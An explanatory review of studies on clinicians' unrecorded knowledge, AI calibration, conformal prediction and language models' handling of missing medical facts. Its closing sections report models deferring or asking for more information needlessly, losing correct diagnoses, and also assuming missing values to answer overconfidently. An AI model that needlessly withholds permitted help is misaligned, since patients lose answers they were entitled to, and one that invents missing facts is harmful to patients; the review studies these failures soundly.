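Studies that compare accuracy cannot show whether clinicians have useful information of their own, because clinicians may have it and still make more errors overall. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an outcome equal to X + U plus random variation. An algorithm is given only X but uses it precisely. An expert sees both X and U, but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and is somewhat inconsistent. The algorithm can be far more accurate than this expert, yet the expert's opinion contains information about U that no algorithm limited to X could supply.

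The researchers therefore ask a narrower question. Let Y be what happens to the patient and D the clinician's decision. If clinicians add nothing to the recorded inputs, then among patients with the same X the decision reveals nothing further about the outcome:

P(Y | X, D) = P(Y | X)

The test compares pairs of patients whose recorded inputs are identical, where the physician admitted one to hospital and sent the other home. If the physician knew nothing relevant beyond those inputs, the choice between the two patients was no better than a coin toss, so swapping the decisions should create errors about as often as it removes them. If swapping creates errors in pair after pair, the physicians must have been able to tell these patients apart using information that was not recorded.

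The full procedure selects many pairs of patients who are as alike as possible and swaps the decisions in each pair with a probability of one half. The swapping is repeated, for example 1,000 times, to produce that many artificial sets of decisions. The p-value is the share of these sets that contain fewer errors than the real decisions, with ties broken at random. It indicates how easily the physicians could have done so well by luck.

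The test does not require a theory of how physicians think. It also applies to every algorithm that uses the same inputs, including ones that nobody has built yet. Its weak point is the pairing, because if the patients in a pair are only similar, a physician might be responding to a small difference in X.

### Patients with gastrointestinal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract between 2014 and 2018. Emergency physicians must decide which of these patients to admit, and they can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to help. It is based on two blood values, blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, liver disease or black stools, or has fainted during this illness. The score runs from 0 to 23, and guidelines allow physicians to send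 home patients who score 0 or 1.

The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They also judged that the physician should have admitted any patient who went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% of the patients met one of these conditions.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
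|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients chosen by physicians | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone with a score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

A rule that admitted every patient with a score above 1 would have been more accurate than the physicians (60% versus 55%). But the most accurate rule in the table would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who needed to stay, so hospitals probably wouldn't adopt it.

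The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine inputs. Swapping the physicians' decisions between the two patients increased errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in 2. It made no difference in the other 956, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome.

If the physicians had known nothing beyond the nine inputs, each of the 44 informative pairs would have been equally likely to count for or against them. The chance of a result at least as favourable to them as 42 to 2 would then be less than one in ten billion. The published p-value is "less than 0.001" because a test using 1,000 artificial data sets cannot produce a lower bound than that. The result does not depend on how bad a missed bleed is compared with an unnecessary admission, since every swap that changes the errors either adds one of each error or removes one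 of each.

The physicians could be less accurate than the rule and still pass the swap test because accuracy depends heavily on how many patients they send home, while the test shows whether they choose the right ones. Out of 1,000 patients, about 580 did not need to stay. The physicians sent home about 139 of them and the rule would have sent home about 191, which accounts for most of the difference in accuracy. But because the physicians were more cautious, they missed about 4 patients who needed to stay, while the rule would have missed about 8. Someone who considers a miss 20 times as bad as an unnecessary admission would prefer the physicians' decisions, although rounding in the published percentages makes this comparison rough.

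Alur and colleagues suggest that one fact the physicians may have used is whether a patient takes blood thinners. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, but the score leaves them out, and they may be missing from the hospital's record if the patient has had little contact with the health system. A physician can find out by asking the patient, so of two patients with the same score, the one on blood thinners is more likely to be admitted, and more likely to need admission. This explanation is plausible, but the test cannot identify which fact the physicians used.

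The test also can't show that the deciding facts were missing from the record. The inputs, X, were only nine values, four of them measurements reduced to broad bands. Everything else counted as U, including the patient's age, other blood tests and any list of medicines. A physician could therefore have passed the test by using more of the record than the score does. Alur and colleagues found similar results when they defined the inputs in other ways, but much of the physicians' advantage may still have come from facts that a better algorithm could also use.

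Admission itself may also have influenced the outcome. A patient sent home has to come back to hospital for an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, so admitted patients may be more likely to have one. Some pairs may therefore favour the physicians because their decision helped cause the outcome used to judge it. The problem is probably smaller at these hospitals than it would be elsewhere, because a gastrointestinal specialist usually made the later decision about the procedure and the researchers counted readmissions. The researchers acknowledge that their test does not correct for it.

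The test shows that the physicians knew something useful, but not how useful it was. Because physicians sent so few patients home, only 44 pairs could affect the result. Alur and colleagues conclude that an algorithm's greater accuracy is not enough to justify automating a decision. They also warn that a hospital should not automate a decision just because physicians fail the test on it, since people may have other reasons to want a physician to decide.

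### Finding the patients for whom an opinion helps

A hospital would want to know in advance which patients would benefit from a clinician's opinion. To find them, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for groups of patients whom no algorithm of a chosen type, such as neural networks with a given design, can meaningfully distinguish. Looking for identical patients does not work with images, because no two X-rays are the same.

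Their definition uses covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. A group S is indistinguishable if, for every algorithm *f* of the chosen type,

|Cov(*f*(X), Y)| ≤ α within S

where α is a small number. In words, none of these algorithms can do much to separate the patients in the group who have the disease from those who do not. The method divides all patients into such groups and then checks, group by group, whether clinicians' opinions still predict the outcome. Where they do, the final prediction uses them, and where they do not, it ignores them.

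In an invented example, half of the patients in one group have a collapsed lung, and no algorithm can tell which half. An algorithm does best by reporting 50% for everyone, with an average squared error of 0.25. A physician says "collapsed" for half of the group and is correct for 70% of the patients. Reporting 70% when the physician says "collapsed" and 30% otherwise reduces the error to 0.21. The researchers prove that the improvement within a group is at least four times the square of the covariance between the physician's opinion and the outcome, less a small allowance for α. The covariance here is 0.10, so the guaranteed improvement is about 0.04, which matches the actual improvement.

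CoDoC, the deferral system that Google researchers tested on mammograms, assigns each range of AI scores to either the algorithm or the clinician. The 2024 method can instead use a clinician's opinion without handing over the case, even when the clinician is less accurate than the algorithm overall. In a test on chest X-rays, its developers report that human judgement could improve the algorithms' predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and that the method could identify these patients beforehand.

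That share depends on the algorithms compared. A physician's opinion may help because they have seen the patient, or because they recognise a pattern in the X-ray that these algorithms have not learned. A better algorithm would remove the second advantage but not the first. The researchers intend the method to cover both, which makes it useful to a hospital but doesn't show how much of the 30% would remain with newer software.

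### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of missing context directly, by giving it to some readers and withholding it from others. Pranav Rajpurkar, who with Topol wrote the editorial in favour of role separation, is one of the paper's four authors, so the experiment is not independent support for his proposal.

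In the August 2026 version of the paper, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. They saw an X-ray alone, with an AI prediction, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of vital signs, laboratory results and the referring doctor's notes. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

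Most of the radiologists saw different patients in each condition, but 33 in Vietnam read X-rays of the same 60 patients in all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray. This let the researchers see how an AI prediction changed a radiologist's opinion of the same patient.

The AI predictions came from CheXpert, which Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It receives only the image. On the two broad findings in the main analysis, shadows in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart, it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, which means that it gave a higher score to a patient with the finding than to one without it 85% of the time. Combining its predictions with the radiologists' opinions in the best possible way would have raised the AUC to 0.88, so the radiologists had information that CheXpert lacked, although the possible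 gain was not very large.

Giving radiologists the clinical history brought their probability estimates 4.0% closer to the correct answers, an improvement of less than one percentage point on an average gap of about 22. Giving them predictions from the AI system CheXpert produced no significant gain on average, although their estimates moved 18.3% closer to CheXpert's. Their estimates improved when CheXpert gave a finding a very low probability and got worse when it gave an intermediate one, and the two effects cancelled out.

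Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai hospital in New York supplied the "correct answers" in this experiment. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. Medical records could not have supplied a better standard for every patient, because many findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test and doctors usually order further tests only for patients they suspect of having a disease.

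This standard makes the gain from clinical history harder to interpret. The five experts had read the same histories, so a radiologist who also reads them may agree with the experts more often even when the history has misled everyone. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with several other definitions of the correct answer, but these also relied on radiologists' opinions. The experiment is good evidence that the history changes an expert's reading, but weaker evidence that it makes the reading more accurate.

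### Two errors in combining information

More information should not make a careful decision-maker less accurate on average, yet the AI predictions did this to the radiologists whenever CheXpert was unsure. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds:

log odds after seeing the AI prediction = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log odds before

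A radiologist who correctly combined the AI's evidence with their own would give each a weight of 1, provided that "evidence from the AI" meant only what the AI prediction added to the radiologist's own reading. In the best-fitting model, the weight on the AI's evidence (*b*) was 0.26 and the weight on the radiologists' own evidence (*d*) was 0.88. This underweighting of the AI's evidence is called automation neglect. Trials of automation bias have found the opposite mistake, in which clinicians give automated advice too much weight.

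Underweighting good advice wastes some of it but should not do harm, because the estimate still moves in the right direction. The harm came from what Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. The radiologists treated the AI prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose 20% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 60%, while the AI system reports 30%. If the radiologist treats the report as separate evidence, they will count it in favour of the finding, because 30% is higher than the usual 20%. They will then raise their estimate to 72%, or to about 63% if they give the AI a weight of 0.26. But the estimate should probably have gone down, because the AI prediction already takes the same shadow into account and is only half as high as the radiologist's.

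The experiment shows the same pattern. When CheXpert reported a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher estimates on average than those who did not, although using the prediction optimally would have lowered their estimates. The researchers calculate that treating their own opinion and CheXpert's as independent pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of their assessments.

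Agarwal and colleagues then used their measurements to work out who should read each X-ray for lung shadows. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 and tried different costs for a missed finding. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI system should decide almost every case alone. If it costs far more, a radiologist should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI prediction.

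Assigning most cases to either the radiologist or the AI system alone is best only because the radiologists combined information badly. If they had combined it correctly, it would be worthwhile for both to work on many more cases. The radiologists had received instructions and 50 practice examples, and longer training might reduce their errors. But the 4% gain from clinical history required no such training, so a hospital that has to choose may find it easier to make sure radiologists receive the history.

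### Once systems read the record and ask questions

The software in both experiments received very little information. The bleeding score used nine values, and CheXpert, which dates from 2019, used one image. Newer systems such as MIRA and AMIE receive much of the information that clinicians had and the earlier software lacked.

Both experiments support the case for clinicians less than they first appear to, because they show that context matters but not that only a clinician can supply it. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment never met the patients, and they gained from reading notes and test results that an AI system could also read. The main obstacle to training CheXpert on such notes was that privacy rules required someone to check each patient's notes by hand before researchers could use them. Software could also ask about blood thinners or find them in a list of prescriptions.

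The errors in combining information may last longer, because they come from the people rather than the software. They could even get worse, because an AI system that has read the same notes as the radiologist relies on more of the same evidence, which makes it a bigger mistake to treat its opinion as independent. But a radiologist could ask a language model what its estimate is based on and notice the overlap, which was impossible with CheXpert because it gave only probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusions apply to generative AI.

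A hospital could adapt the swap test to a newer system. Almost no two patients have identical full records, but the 2023 paper explains that patients can also be matched on the output of one particular algorithm. The hospital would pair patients who had received the same probability of a disease from the system, then swap their clinicians' diagnoses. If the swaps mostly created errors, the clinicians would know something that the system had missed. The test would not show whether a better system could have found the same fact in the record.

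The adapted test could also underestimate clinicians, because a full record contains their work. When a physician presses on a patient's abdomen, finds it rigid and types this into the notes, the finding becomes part of X. A system that reads the notes may then do as well as the physician, who would appear to add nothing in the swap test. If the hospital therefore stopped the examinations, the system would lose the information that made it accurate.

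Whether a clinician is needed therefore depends on what it would take to move the missing fact into X:

| Where the fact is | Example | What would bring it into X |
|---|---|---|
| In another record | A blood thinner prescribed elsewhere | Access to that record |
| In the patient's memory | Weight loss since the spring | A question |
| In the patient's body | A rigid abdomen | A physical examination |
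| In the patient's appearance or behaviour | Confusion, or a grey and sweating face | A camera, or a person who sees the patient |
| In something the patient would rather hide | Heavy drinking, or violence at home | The patient's trust |

Software is already taking over much of the first two rows. Someone still has to carry out the physical examination, but a nurse can record a breathing rate or a swollen leg and leave the diagnosis to someone else. This is harder for findings that take training to recognise, such as a faint heart murmur. If the nurse doesn't hear the murmur, it will be missing from X, and the system will treat the heart as normal or as unexamined, depending on how the form records a blank.

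Observation is harder to hand over, because nobody can list beforehand everything worth noticing. A form may have a box for blood pressure but none for a patient who used to dress carefully and has come in wearing a stained shirt, which might be an early sign of dementia or depression. Such facts are the closest medical equivalent of the broken leg. But clinicians can also read too much into them, the mistake that Dawes, Faust and Meehl described, since a stained shirt often means only that the patient spilled some food. A clinician who notices one can ask a further question or order a test before overruling the AI system, which gives others evidence they can check.

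Trust in a doctor could make patients more or less candid. One patient may admit to heavy drinking only to a doctor they have known for years, while another may find it easier to type the answer to a computer than to say it to someone whose opinion they value. The first patient would give a conversational system a false or incomplete history, and the system would have no more reason to doubt it than any other typed answer. Weiner and Schwartz's results suggest that a physician would not reliably notice the false or missing information either, unless the patient dropped a hint and the physician followed it up.

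## Whether an AI system can tell when a case exceeds its limits

An AI system that lacks a decisive fact can still be safe if it hands the case to a clinician. It must use only the information it receives to tell which cases it can handle. The three main methods are setting a cut-off on the system's stated confidence, adding an alarm for inputs unlike the training data, and using conformal prediction, which returns a list of possible diagnoses that contains the right one at a stated rate.

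### Confidence and cut-offs

A system with a confidence cut-off abstains when its confidence in a diagnosis falls below a set level, and a clinician takes the case. This helps only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, diagnoses given at 90% confidence should be right nine times in ten.

To measure calibration, researchers sort a system's answers into bins by stated confidence. They then compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each bin *b* weighted by its number of answers:

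error = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a system gives 600 answers at 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and gives 400 answers at 70% confidence and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or seven percentage points.

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six language models 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The models answered each question and then rated their certainty from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had calibration errors of about 6 points, compared with 12.7 for GPT-4o. Accuracy did not reliably predict calibration. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model, at 90.4%, but the fifth best calibrated, because it was overconfident.

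The average gap between confidence and accuracy also ranged from 4.1 points for questions about skin disease to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. If the larger gap were the same at every confidence level, answers given at 90% confidence would be right only about 76% of the time. A cut-off that worked well in dermatology would then let through many more errors in preventive medicine. Exam questions also include all the necessary facts, so good calibration on them does not show that a model's confidence would fall if a patient left something out.

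To choose a cut-off, a hospital can take past cases with known diagnoses and look for a confidence level above which the system was right often enough. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, recommend a version that allows for chance. It finds a cut-off λ for which

P(answer is correct | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

holds with a probability that the hospital chooses, such as 95%. Here α is the error rate that the hospital will tolerate. They tried this on photographs of skin lesions and on microscope images of tissue. Rejecting more of the doubtful images raised the accuracy they could guarantee, but only up to a point. Beyond it so few past cases remained above the cut-off that nobody could be sure of the accuracy there.

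A stricter cut-off also withholds more correct answers, and Boie and colleagues conclude that no single level suits every use.

### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

Software trained on adults' chest X-rays may report high confidence about a child's X-ray, because its confidence score compares the possible diagnoses with one another and does not measure how familiar the image is. A separate alarm can measure familiarity. In a common design, the software turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its features, then measures how far a new image's numbers are from those of the training images. Developers set the alarm to go off for a small share of ordinary cases, such as 5%, and a clinician takes every case that triggers it.

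Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans are unfamiliar and the alarm catches 80 of them. It will also flag 5% of the other 9,900, which makes 495 false alarms. Only 80 of the 575 flagged scans are unfamiliar, and the system might have read some of those 80 correctly.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) is a case study of data that changed with the COVID-19 pandemic. It used two statistical tests that compare a whole batch of new data with the old. Both tests detected a change in every prediction task, but they could not distinguish the changes that severely damaged predictions from the harmless ones. Each prediction was a list of answers that should have contained the right one 90% of the time, but the actual rate ranged from 12% to 100% depending on the task. The tasks used tables of data rather than medical images, so the result suggests a risk for hospitals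 but does not measure its size.

Missing values can even make a patient look more like the patients in the training data. Much medical software requires a number in every field, and a common solution is to fill a blank with the typical value from that data. The patient then appears typical in the fields that nobody has checked.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a system's probabilities into a list of diagnoses. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version that scores each diagnosis as 1 minus the probability the system assigns to it, so a likely diagnosis has a low score.

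Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients with known diagnoses whose records were not used to train the system. For each patient, it calculates the score of the correct diagnosis, which is 1 minus the probability the system gave that diagnosis. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. Say this is 0.85. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%. If the system gives pneumonia 62%, heart failure 21% and a blood clot in the lungs 12%, the list is pneumonia and heart failure.

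The guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where Y is the correct diagnosis, C(X) is the list and α is the tolerated error rate, here 10%. The reasoning is short. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 earlier ones, the score of the new patient's correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The chance that it falls within the first 90 is 90%. The guarantee holds even for a poor system, which will simply produce longer lists.

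This guarantee depends on what statisticians call exchangeability, which means that the new cases resemble the calibration cases so closely that shuffling the two together would make no difference. The guarantee is also an average over all patients. Mehrtens and colleagues give a hypothetical skin clinic where 95% of the patients are white and 5% are black. Lists that contain the right diagnosis for 92% of the white patients and 62% of the black patients still meet a 90% target overall. In their own test on seven skin conditions, the overall rate matched the guarantee, but the lists included the correct diagnosis more often than guaranteed for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026), which develops a newer form of the method, also warns that the average rate implies nothing about subgroups.

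The list for the lung patient leaves out a 12% chance of a blood clot, although clinicians test for clots at much lower probabilities. The basic method treats every omitted diagnosis as equally bad.

When there are only two possible answers, such as benign and malignant, the list may be uninformative. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a system could meet a 90% target by listing both answers for 90 patients in 100 and only the wrong one for the other ten. When they grouped their seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most of the lists contained both answers.

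They also tested the method on cases that differed from the calibration cases. Their tissue classifier had learned from slides from three clinics, and at two other clinics its lists missed the guaranteed rate. Changing only the proportion of tumour images, with the same clinics and equipment, also broke the guarantee. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored it. A hospital can therefore repair the method, but it needs its own cases with known diagnoses, and new ones whenever its mix of patients changes.

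*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports a harsher test. Eniolade used the records of 400 patients at a hospital in India to build five models that detect chronic kidney disease, then ran them on 97 patients in Boston. The models' lists were again meant to contain the right answer for 90% of patients. They did so for 80% to 98% of the Indian patients held back for testing, but for only 21% to 25% of the patients in Boston.

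Eniolade meant this as a stress test. Kidney disease was much rarer among the Boston patients (24% against 62.5%), and 7 of the 24 inputs were missing from their records, so typical Indian values filled the gaps. A collapse in performance was to be expected, but it is more worrying that the lists showed so little of it. Four of the five models still named exactly one answer for at least 80% of the Boston patients, which a clinician would read as certainty. One model named a single answer for everyone and was right for 23.7%, the same score it would have got by declaring every patient ill.

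### Patients with identical inputs

Recalibration can adjust for a new scanner or a new mix of patients, but it cannot help when the deciding fact is missing from the recorded inputs (X), as it was for the two men with identical chest X-rays.

In an invented example, 1,000 patients with a sore calf give identical answers on an online form, and the system attributes the pain to a muscle strain. This is correct for 980 of them. The other 20 have a blood clot in the leg. Only those 20 had a recent operation, which the form has no question about. The system reports 98% confidence for every patient, which is perfectly calibrated because it is right 98% of the time.

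Any confidence cut-off either accepts all 1,000 answers or defers them all to clinicians. If the hospital sets the cut-off at 95%, the 20 patients with clots receive the wrong diagnosis. At 99%, clinicians have to see all 1,000 patients to find those 20. Deferring half of the patients at random would catch about 10 clots, but clinicians would also review about 490 patients needlessly.

The other methods do no better, because anything that software calculates from X alone has the same value for every patient with the same X. All 1,000 inputs lie at the same distance from the training data, so an alarm based on that distance goes off for everyone or for no one. Conformal prediction gives every patient the same list of diagnoses, whether that is "strain" or "strain or clot". Deferral by score band puts them all in one band.

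Long patient records are rarely identical, but if they differ only in ways unrelated to clots, the differences don't help find the 20. The swap test on patients with digestive bleeding could show afterwards that clinicians had been telling such patients apart, but it could not identify them beforehand.

Now suppose that the form adds a question about operations in the past month. Thirty patients answer yes, including all 20 with clots.

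| | Patients | Clots | Confidence in "strain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the question | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |
| No recent operation | 970 | 0 | 100% |
| Recent operation | 30 | 20 | 33% |

A cut-off of 95% now defers 30 patients and catches every clot. The system's confidence is perfectly calibrated with and without the question, so a calibration study would not show that the original form collected too little information.

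The system cannot identify the 20 patients from the original form, but its developers can list the kinds of fact that the form leaves out. A conversational system can also ask about these facts if it detects that they are missing.

### How language models respond to missing facts

*Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) describes how clinicians diagnose a disease at once when its critical signs are present and gather more evidence when they are absent, whereas a classifier returns a diagnosis for every patient. The paper builds its account of diagnosis on this difference. Mathematically, the clinicians' rule is a partial function, which has no value for some patients, and the classifier's is a complete one.

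They assumed this in their model rather than measuring it, and the assumption overrates clinicians. The internists whom Weiner and Schwartz tested followed up only about half of the hints about patients' lives. The assumption is fair for classifiers, though, unless someone has added an option to abstain. Language models could behave either way, and researchers have tested them by removing facts from medical questions.

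*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) reports the most direct test. It took 50 conversations from HealthBench, a public collection of health conversations released by OpenAI, and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. A good response would acknowledge the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question, while a confident, definitive answer counted as over-commitment. No answer key exists for such responses, so four language models judged them, one from each company whose model was tested.

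Afrasyab also gave the models 100 exam questions, removing the patient description from each and adding an option to answer that there was not enough information. Choosing any other option counted as a failure.

| Model | Over-commitment, judged by GPT-5.5 | Over-commitment, judged by the other companies' models | Failures on exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% | 17% |
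| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% | 15% |

GPT-5.5 ranks second when it judges its own responses and close to last when other companies' models judge them. All four models had answered at least 92% of the exam questions correctly when the questions were complete, so a lack of medical knowledge does not explain their failures.

Afrasyab, who is a physician, and two independent clinicians then rated 50 of the responses without knowing which model had written them. One of the independent clinicians considered 52% appropriate and the other 70%. The AI judges accepted between 66% and 84% of the same responses. Even when all four AI judges approved, the stricter clinician disagreed about a quarter of the time. The real rate of over-commitment may therefore be well above the figures in the table.

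How much higher the figure is depends on what counts as good practice. The two clinicians disagreed about 13 of the 50 responses, and Afrasyab suggests that this may reflect two defensible policies. One doctor may want the AI system to ask a question before giving any advice, while another accepts advice that is safe whatever the answer.

The deletions were also crude. Of 33 shortened messages that Afrasyab checked, 24 broke off mid-word, 14 still contained enough for an answer, and 7 asked for rewriting or administrative help. Real omissions are probably harder to notice than a message that stops mid-word, because a patient who does not think to mention an operation can still write in full sentences. Afrasyab's company funded the study, but the gap between the AI judges and the stricter clinician does not depend on Afrasyab's ratings.

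Machcha and colleagues had a language model find and delete the details that decided each of a large set of exam questions, while keeping the questions readable. They measured various models' uncertainty by the length of their conformal lists. Deleting the details made the lists only slightly longer. Adding "I abstain" to the possible answers, without deleting anything, usually had a much larger effect.

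Griot and colleagues argued in 2025, using a test called MetaMedQA, that language models lack the metacognition, or awareness of what they do and don't know, needed for reliable medical reasoning. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reanalysis of the test, objects that metacognition is several abilities rather than one. A model might be more confident when it is right, yet fail to notice that the correct option is missing, that a question has no knowable answer, or that it should abstain. Afrasyab's results fit this objection. Opus 4.8 did best in conversation but had the most failures on the exam questions, although with 100 questions the differences between models could be due to chance.

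Language models that grade medical answers show a similar weakness. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians declined to grade more often as the questions got harder, but the two AI graders that agreed most closely with them never declined. A model can therefore agree well with physicians on ordinary cases and still give no signal on difficult ones.

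### When a missing fact matters

An AI system doesn't need to stop every time a fact is missing, because the fact may not affect the answer. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell when a missing fact could change the answer. It used 16 clinical scores, which are simple sums with a threshold. One score, for stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, gives two points for a previous stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older. A total of two or more means high risk.

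A patient with a previous stroke is at high risk even if nothing else is recorded. If the record lists only high blood pressure and omits whether the patient has diabetes, the risk category depends on that missing fact. Let *S*_min and *S*_max be the lowest and highest total risk scores that the known facts allow, and let *T* be the threshold for high risk. The patient is certainly at high risk if *S*_min ≥ *T* and certainly below the threshold if *S*_max < *T*. Otherwise, the category is uncertain.

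The researchers tested eight models, each only on scores that it had explained correctly. They ran every case with both an ordinary prompt and one that told the model to say "unable to determine" when in doubt. The table shows the share of correct responses for the worst and the best model.

| | Ordinary prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All facts present | 93–100% | 96–100% |
| Facts missing, answer still certain | 80–100% | 62–100% |
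| Facts missing, answer uncertain | 11–64% | 43–86% |

The 11% figure was for GPT-5.2. The researchers had the models reason step by step and examined the 125 errors. In 102 of them, the model had assumed a plausible value for the missing item and continued. This is the same mistake as filling blanks with typical values, and it is most dangerous for atypical patients. Asking the models to check their own answers did not help.

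These cases should be easy because each score comes with a complete list of the facts required to calculate it, whereas no such list exists for a patient who reports tiredness.

### Choosing the next question

A question is worth asking if the possible answers would change the diagnosis. Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, built a system that works this out with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one diagnosis is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more of them:

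H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The expected gain from a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. If pneumonia has a probability of 50% and a blood clot in the lungs and a heart attack have 25% each, the entropy is 1.5 bits. A question that settled whether the patient had pneumonia would leave 0.5 bits on average, a gain of 1 bit. A question that settled whether the patient had a clot would leave about 0.69 bits on average, a gain of 0.81, so the system should ask about pneumonia. MedClarify also treats closely related diseases as partly the same, so that it does not use questions to tell two kinds of pneumonia apart.

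In one case, a 50-year-old man had severe pain in his lower chest. A language model that chose its questions without this calculation asked ten, nearly all about the heart, lungs and blood vessels, and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had been drinking, and correctly diagnosed an inflamed pancreas.

Wong and colleagues first measured how hiding information affected the accuracy of the underlying model, Llama 3.3. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results, by 16.6 without scans, and by about 7 when either symptoms or the physical examination was hidden. They then hid all of these, along with the patient's medical and social history, and let MedClarify ask questions. Across 469 cases, it was 26.9 points more accurate than a model that answered at once. It was 5.7 points more accurate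 than one that asked questions without the calculation, so most of the gain came from asking questions at all.

Even so, MedClarify was right in only 36% to 48% of these cases, depending on the dataset, after asking about nine questions per case. As in the other simulations, a program played the patient. A real patient at home cannot report the result of a blood test they have not had.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested newer models (versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT) without such a calculation. They created 200 situations by revealing a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the facts in each of 50 synthetic cases, and did not tell the models how much was missing. Each model could give a diagnosis, ask one question or hand the case to a clinician. At least two models chose differently in 137 of the situations. When given every fact, Qwen still asked for more information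 in half of the cases, while GPT did so in 2%.

When Qwen did ask questions, they were hardly better than random ones. It reached the right diagnosis in 43.8% of situations after a question it chose and in 38.1% after a random one, a difference that could be chance. Its own questions seemed to make it more likely to give a diagnosis, which it did in 67.6% of situations, compared with 57.1% after random ones. But when it gave one, it was right about as often either way, so a system that asks questions may look careful without diagnosing any better.

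*MeDxAgent* (2026) describes a system with a separate component that lists what is missing from the case so far. Early on, it looks for general gaps, such as missing vital signs, and later for facts that would distinguish between the leading diagnoses. Using a separate component makes sense because language models tend to follow the user's lead. Physicians who reviewed responses for *MedRedFlag* (2026) found that when someone asked about an assumed diagnosis, such as lymphoma, the model discussed lymphoma without first asking about other symptoms. A study of 21 models in *JAMA Network Open* also found that their reasoning was still limited at initial diagnosis, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*.

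### The cost of too much caution

Developers could make any of these systems safer in one respect by having it defer more often, but it may then make fewer correct diagnoses. In Yang and Wu's comparison, Qwen made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones in the 200 situations when it could only diagnose or abstain. When it could also ask for more facts or defer, it no longer made 43 of those correct diagnoses and 14 of the wrong ones. It also made some new diagnoses, both right and wrong, so overall it made 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only 2 fewer wrong ones. Part of the loss came from cases where it asked for more facts when none were left.

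With the cautious prompt, all eight models in Watanabe and colleagues' study did better when the answer was uncertain, and six of them did no worse when it was certain. The other two, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, did worse on the certain cases, with Llama's score falling from 81% to 62%. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that reducing premature answers inevitably produces more needless abstention, but a trade-off across models does not have to occur in every model. The number of cases per model was small.

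A system can also be too cautious in some cases and not cautious enough in others. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites Ramaswamy and colleagues' study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that advises people on whether to seek care. In written test cases, the tool recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Making all of its advice more urgent would reduce the first figure but raise the second. To reduce both, the tool has to get better at distinguishing urgent cases from non-urgent ones.

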